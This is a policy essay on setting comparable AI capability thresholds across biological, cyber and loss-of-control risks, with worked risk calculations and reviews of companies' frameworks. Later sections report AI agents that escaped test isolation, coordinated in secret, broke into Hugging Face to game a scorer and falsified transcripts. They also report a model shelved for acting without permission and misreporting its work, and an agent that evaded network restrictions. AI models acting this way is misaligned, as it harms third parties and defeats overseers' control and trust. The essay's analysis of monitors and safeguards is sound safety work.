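*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that evaluators could compare the threshold with either the average estimate of uplift or the top of its confidence interval. The choice matters most where the evidence is poor. For example, if the threshold were a doubling of success, the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would pass on the average estimate (1.4 times) but fail on the top of the interval (2.62 times). A regulator that always used the top of the interval would apply the same standard of proof everywhere, but it would be stricter in biology than in a domain where cheap, repeatable tests can narrow the interval.

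A regulator could also require the same safeguards at every threshold. The remaining risks would then be equal only if the risks were equal beforehand and the safeguards worked equally well in every domain. For example, a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in two domains would leave 1% of the original risk in each, so the domain that started with the larger risk would still have the larger risk.

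For severe harms, equal probability above a common severity floor is probably the easiest of these aims to turn into a capability threshold. But it counts a disaster with 1,000 deaths the same as one with 100,000, so a regulator would need several floors, each with its own probability limit, to account for the size of the disaster.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want developers to start with a risk limit, map the paths to harm, and find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They don't work through an example with numbers. Here is one, in which every figure is an assumption:

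1. The regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people.
2. It divides this equally among four domains, so each gets 25 in a million.
3. Analysts estimate that 5 capable groups a year attempt a biological attack on this scale, and 2,000 attempt a cyberattack.
4. They divide each domain's share by the number of attempts. The model may raise the chance of success by 5 in a million per biological attempt, and by about 1 in 80 million per cyber attempt.
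5. Evaluators look for the level of capability at which a model would help that much, and put the threshold there, or lower to leave a safety margin.

The regulator does not have to split the total equally in step 2. It could give biology 70% and the other domains 10% each, which would raise the biological allowance to 14 in a million per attempt and cut the cyber allowance to 1 in 200 million. It could also leave the total undivided, as the FAA does for the hazards of a rocket launch.

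Counting attempts makes little sense for loss of control, which doesn't require an attacker. Analysts might instead count the tasks AI agents carry out. If agents perform a billion tasks a year, a share of 25 in a million allows a 1 in 40 trillion chance of disaster per task. No test could directly demonstrate a chance that low, so developers would have to base their case on the model's abilities and the controls around it.

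### How far the answer moves

The number of attempts is hard to know because groups preparing mass murder try to keep their plans secret, and many give up before anyone notices. The table shows the results if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Ten times fewer attempts | Original estimate | Ten times more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attempts per year | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Allowed rise per attempt | 50 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
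| Cyber attempts per year | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Allowed rise per attempt | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 800 million |

The original estimates allow 400 times as much help per attempt in biology as in cyber. If both estimates are off by a factor of ten in opposite directions, that ratio could be as low as 4 or as high as 40,000. An error in the overall limit would do less to make the thresholds unequally strict, because it would change both allowances by the same factor.

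The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a group needs three years even with a model's help, a model released today can't cause a biological disaster within the first 12 months. A regulator that counted only harm in the first year would be strict about cyberattacks but would hardly restrict biological weapons. It should count all the harm that results from a year's use of the model, even if the deaths come later.

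### Finding the matching test score

The last step is the most difficult, because evaluators measure skills and need a risk model to estimate how those skills change the chance of a successful attack. Suppose a biological attack has five stages, and that without AI a group's chances of getting through them are 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 2%. The group's chance of completing all five is then 20 in a million. An allowed rise of 5 in a million is a quarter of that, so an AI model that raised one of the 10% stages to 12.5% would use up the allowance. An AI model that made success at every stage 5% more likely, for instance by raising 10% to 10.5%, would exceed it.

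Evaluators would struggle to detect such small effects. A trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5%, by the usual statistical formula. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. With these figures, waiting for a trial to show a clear effect would mean accepting far more risk than the limit allows.

A more capable model may also attract more attackers. If 10 groups tried each year instead of 5, the extra attempts would add 100 in a million to the yearly chance of disaster, four times the domain's share, even if the model didn't improve anyone's chance of success. A capability threshold can't prevent this unless the risk model includes AI's effect on people's willingness to try.

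*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to connect test results to risk. A Bayesian network links uncertain factors, such as a model's skill and an attacker's success, so that the probability of each factor depends on the ones that influence it. When analysts learn more about one factor, they can update their estimates of the others. The paper applies the method to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money.

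A small network for the biological example shows how this could work. Analysts believe there is a 30% chance that a model helps attackers, raising their chance of success by 8 in a million per attempt. Otherwise it adds nothing, so the expected rise is 2.4 in a million. A model that helps attackers passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 40% of the time. The table shows how the estimates change if the model passes that test and then a second, independent test that is equally informative.

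| | Chance that the model really helps | Expected rise per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30% | 2.4 in a million |
| After passing one test | 49% | 3.9 in a million |
| After passing both tests | 68% | 5.5 in a million |

The model exceeds the allowance of 5 in a million only after it passes the second test. This lets a regulator apply the same limit to domains with different kinds of evidence, without waiting for proof in any of them. But the result depends heavily on the starting guess of 30% and on how much the model is assumed to help, so two teams could follow the method correctly and still set very different thresholds.

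Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one, but they don't offer a definitive threshold for cyber.

### What comparisons of real thresholds have found

Developers don't publish enough for anyone to run this calculation backwards and work out how much risk their published thresholds allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two colleagues then checked that they had treated the companies consistently.

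Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that copied the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company expressed the level of risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented a process for choosing that level.

The same company can be stricter in one domain than in another. For misuse, xAI set a severity floor of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it didn't define a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to attach explicit acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models because it considered them exploratory. Safeguards were uneven too. The highest company score for protections against theft was 74%, while the highest for measures against loss of control was 30%, with a median of 6%. A company could set its loss-of-control threshold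 at the right capability and still have little idea how to respond when a model reached it.

These scores don't measure how strict the thresholds are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn a good score for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high. The rankings also depend on what the researchers count. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

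Jackson and colleagues compared what the companies' cyber thresholds actually require. The table shows some of the variation.

| Company | Attacker | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Microsoft (Critical) | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Finding and exploiting major flaws, or, for the expert, using new strategies against hardened targets |
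| Magic | A malicious expert, or a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing | A tenfold cut in the expert's costs, or a substantial chance that the student breaks critical infrastructure |
| Meta | Not specified | Automatically taking over a well-protected company network, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge |

It's hard to say which of these thresholds is strictest. Magic's tenfold cut in cost is the easiest to measure, but judging how strict it is requires an estimate of how many experts would attack if attacks were cheaper. A model could cross Amazon's threshold by helping a student with one valuable security flaw and remain far below Meta's, because taking over a whole network requires many other skills. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but hadn't specified thresholds. xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological,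 radiological and nuclear weapons, and relied on its models refusing harmful cyber requests.

Even identically worded thresholds could differ in strictness, because developers measure added risk against different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed research on each stage of risk management, found that these baselines include human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Suppose a threshold allows each model to add up to 5 in a million to the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the baseline is the previous model, ten successive models could each add 4 in a million and stay within the threshold, while together adding 40 in a million.

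Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues contrast Meta, which used some thresholds to stop development or release, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly used them to trigger stronger safeguards. A high threshold that stops a release could therefore be stricter overall than a low one that only triggers stronger safeguards.

### One uplift rule for four kinds of weapon

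Researchers at Amazon, working with weapons experts from Nemesys Insights, have tried applying one rule to several domains. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The results come from 527 participants, who wrote plans as a fictional attacker.

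Some participants used only the internet and others used the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts then rated every plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

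| Domain | Rated as expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a regulator shouldn't rely on the quality of a model's answers alone. The experts rated the model's instruction about equally highly in both domains, but the model met the rule for material uplift only in the radiological one. Before wider release, the developers trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the problem and updated its content filters. When retested, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

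The rule requires the same uplift in each domain, but it isn't equally strict in the other senses. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved an attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, while the nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain and hand over nuclear material. An attack that causes 100 casualties also counts the same as an outbreak that could spread worldwide, so a 10% improvement may represent far more expected deaths in the biological domain than in the radiological one.

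The rule is also coarse compared with the earlier risk limit. If the experts' ratings were accurate, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance that an attempt succeeds would mean one extra mass-casualty attack every two years, assuming 5 attempts a year. That is 20,000 times the 25 in a million that the worked example allows. The true increase is probably much smaller, because the experts were judging plans on paper and many real attackers would fail before carrying out their plans. But nobody knows how much smaller, and Gupta and colleagues can't ethically test it by letting people try. Their rule is better for showing that a model makes a noticeable difference than for showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

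A second test varies by domain. It compares the estimated chance of success with how often known past attempts led to attacks. Oddly, this gives a higher, more lenient threshold to a domain where past attackers often succeeded. The test makes sense for checking whether a plan is realistic, but it would be a poor way to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### When unequal limits make sense

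A regulator might have good reasons to accept more risk in one domain than in another. For example, some dangerous abilities are more useful than others. A model's ability to find flaws in software also helps companies fix them, while detailed knowledge of how to spread a nerve agent has few peaceful uses. Koessler and colleagues would allow higher risk limits where the benefits are greater. They add that regulators should count the benefits when they define a limit, even if they ignore them when they apply it. If regulators counted benefits when applying a limit, a company could argue for an exception each time it had a profitable model to release.

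Another reason is that some harms are harder to undo. A bank can repay stolen money, but nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic, and people might never regain control of an AI system that escaped. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for severe and irreversible harms. Dutch nuclear regulators do something similar for large accidents. They allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in a billion chance of one that kills 1,000. The second limit is 100 times stricter than it would be if they considered only expected deaths.

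Reversibility can also justify different thresholds for the same ability. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore suggests stricter limits for open models, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert.

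The cost of prevention matters too, as the figures from Tengs and colleagues suggest. Suppose cyber and biological risks each cause 10 expected deaths a year. Preventing one death costs $1 million in cyber and $4 million in biology, and the developer has $20 million to spend. If it has to keep the two risks equal, it can reduce each to 6 deaths, for a total of 12. If it can spend the money where it prevents the most deaths, it can eliminate the cyber deaths for $10 million and prevent 2.5 biological deaths with the rest, for a total of 7.5. Equal limits would lead to 4.5 more deaths a year. Real safeguards get more expensive as the remaining risk shrinks, so the best plan would rarely eliminate one danger completely.

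A company can use any of these arguments to defend almost any threshold, because benefits are easy to exaggerate and a developer knows more than the regulator about what its safeguards cost. To address this, the regulator could start from equal limits for equally severe harms and require a published reason for each departure. For example, if it allowed ten times as much cyber risk as biological risk because hacking tools also help defenders, security experts could check whether defenders were benefiting, and the regulator could tighten the cyber limit if they weren't.

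## AI dangers that span more than one category

A danger that doesn't belong to any one category could go uncaught even if a regulator made every threshold equally strict. Between May 2025 and September 2026, capability thresholds led Anthropic once and OpenAI three times to add safeguards, more or less as planned. But no threshold stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. When OpenAI shelved a model two months later, it didn't mention a threshold in its reasons.

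### Thresholds that triggered safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The company added filters aimed narrowly at such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal, a protection that was useful in every domain.

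OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It had begun preparing a month earlier by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts. In February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Its cyber safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering automatically and checking later for misuse. Neither rating required new safeguards in the other category.

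The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber rating was much more direct. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and showed that attackers could use them.

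OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop Astra if it seems to be doing something nobody authorised. The monitors affect users in every domain, and OpenAI warns that they may interrupt long tasks, as well as work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

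These cases support separate thresholds, at least as a defence against people who misuse a model. Each company knew which danger it was guarding against and could aim its filters at it. In three of the four cases, the company acted because it couldn't rule the danger out, so the thresholds were useful even though the tests were inconclusive. However, the record includes only thresholds that companies announced, and outsiders wouldn't know if a company had crossed one without noticing or without telling anyone.

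### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran many *agents*, copies of a model that each work on a task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some agents managed to leave messages for each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release; Astra was not involved. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity.

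Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the message board.

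The attack required cyber skill, because the agents had to find and exploit unreported security flaws. It also required poor alignment. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed it would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way.

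Coordination made the other problems worse. The agents divided up the work and shared what they found, and METR concludes that they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

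METR's investigation covered only about a week of activity. The investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. They also found agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Falsified records, like sandbagging, make tests in every category harder to trust.

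### Why the thresholds didn't stop the attack

OpenAI's rule requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use might have applied. Tens of thousands of agents is certainly large scale, but a test isn't the same as ordinary use. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also suggested that the rule might apply only if the model could work by itself for long periods.

OpenAI's governance framework had tiers for loss of control two months before the attack, and OpenAI applies the framework to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. But these tiers describe what a single model can do. An agent that couldn't have escaped and attacked another company on its own might have been well below the higher tiers, even if a thousand copies of it could have done so together.

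The immediate problem was that OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to see what the models could do. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning wasn't running either. A company can't apply a cyber threshold until it has measured a model's cyber capability, and in this case the measurement was dangerous. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

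Later tests suggest that ordinary safeguards would have helped a lot. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce its tendency to attack the systems around it more than a hundredfold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying what the agents had done.

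Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI also failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know how significant those messages were.

The incident is therefore weaker evidence against separate categories than it appears. Even a perfect list would have helped little if OpenAI had still run its most dangerous tests without monitoring and overlooked the warnings.

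### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions.

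None of these reasons involves crossing a capability threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and try to correct the behaviour with further training. This suggests the company objected to how the model behaved rather than what it could do.

A threshold may still have played an indirect part. The original GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI holds models with such abilities to a very high standard of alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking, so its cyber capability may have raised the standard that the model failed to meet. It's unclear from Jain's explanation whether OpenAI would have released a weaker model with the same faults.

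OpenAI could add a threshold for alignment, but it would be hard to define because the results depend so much on the test. The table compares two tests of whether a model would carry out unauthorised attacks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | 0% |
| AISI's test, with simulated targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

With a limit of 10%, Astra would pass OpenAI's test and fail AISI's, while Sol would fail OpenAI's and pass AISI's. OpenAI counted attempts to attack the systems around the test, whereas AISI counted completed attacks on outside software that the model had no permission to target. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's warning that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation. OpenAI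 had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of its own tests.

### Safeguards that apply to every category

In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. The table shows what OpenAI had introduced by November and which safeguards still depend on a cyber rating or on cyber work.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Specific to cyber? |
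|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests in which models use tools | Models at least as capable as Sol | No |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | Since OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability | Yes |
| Strictest security for research | Work with Astra or cyber models, and other cyber-related work | Yes |
| Training without live internet access | Frontier models | No |
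| An approved safety case | Research jobs in which models act as agents | No |
| A safety review | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release | No |

Most of these rules would apply to a model whatever its rating in biology or cybersecurity. At each safety review, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. That resembles the overall judgement in the EU's Code of Practice, although OpenAI doesn't present it as a way to add up risks.

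Requiring a safety case could also help with dangers that span categories, because a team has to explain why a particular piece of work is safe, including how its safeguards might fail together. How much this helps depends on the quality of the safety case. When OpenAI proposed safety cases in September, it said it was still working towards full ones and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An "approved safety case" in November may therefore have been a fairly modest document.

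Most of the new safeguards target a model that acts without permission. They would do much less to stop a person from using a released model to design a pathogen. OpenAI still needs a biological threshold to decide when to add filters against that kind of misuse.

On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Training was then paused for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome.

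In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that it can stop all output from a research job within 35 seconds of being told to. If Control Room fails, the models it supervises can't run. The 35-second stop would have saved little time in September if people spent most of the delay deciding what to do. Monitoring systems can now send the stop instruction themselves, which would help more if they don't raise too many false alarms.

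### Was a category missing?

A defender of separate thresholds could argue that these problems arise because the list of categories is incomplete. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that explanation well. Its reported faults all concerned how well it followed instructions and described its actions, so a good alignment threshold might have been enough to catch them, without anyone assessing biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem by including undermining safeguards in its research categories, but it never set High or Critical levels for those categories.

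The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain this way. The agents' hacking skill became dangerous because they were willing to misuse it, and communication let them do more with it. OpenAI's three tracked categories and five research categories form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. The company could write rules for a few of these combinations, as it did for hacking and long-range autonomy, but it would have to guess which ones mattered. Coordination among copies of one model is not one of the eight categories.

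A single category for loss of control might cover skill, alignment and coordination together, but it would be so broad that evaluators would again have to decide how to combine very different results.

Evaluators could test these explanations by comparing agents that work alone with agents in groups. Suppose an agent working alone tries to break out in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Among 100 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the chance is also about 10% for 100 agents that can communicate, evaluators can test single agents and allow for how many of them will run. If it is 60%, a threshold based on single agents would miss most of the danger. The experiment should also count successful attempts, since agents that share discoveries may succeed more often even if they don't try more often.

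Outside researchers would need a lot of access to investigate the root cause of an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. Being able to remove parts of that data and see what changed would also help. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained some agents to work in teams. If the communication disappeared without that training, developers would know where to look for it and might be able to test for it in advance.

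A longer list of categories could also be tested on past incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California is suing OpenAI and alleges that its models were involved in 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If investigators can confirm enough of these, one team could use half of them to draw up new categories and thresholds. Another team could then check how many of the other half those thresholds would have caught, using only the test results OpenAI had before each incident. If the thresholds caught nearly all of them, the original list was probably too short. If many incidents involved models below every new threshold, combinations would be the more likely explanation. But the incidents all come from one company and may share causes, so even a good result might not apply to other developers.

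OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and data. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which could provide better evidence than reconstructing an attack afterwards. A serious incident with a model below every threshold on a longer list would be strong evidence that the list had missed a combination. A few years without such an incident would be harder to interpret, because the monitoring and isolation that now apply to every category might have prevented one.
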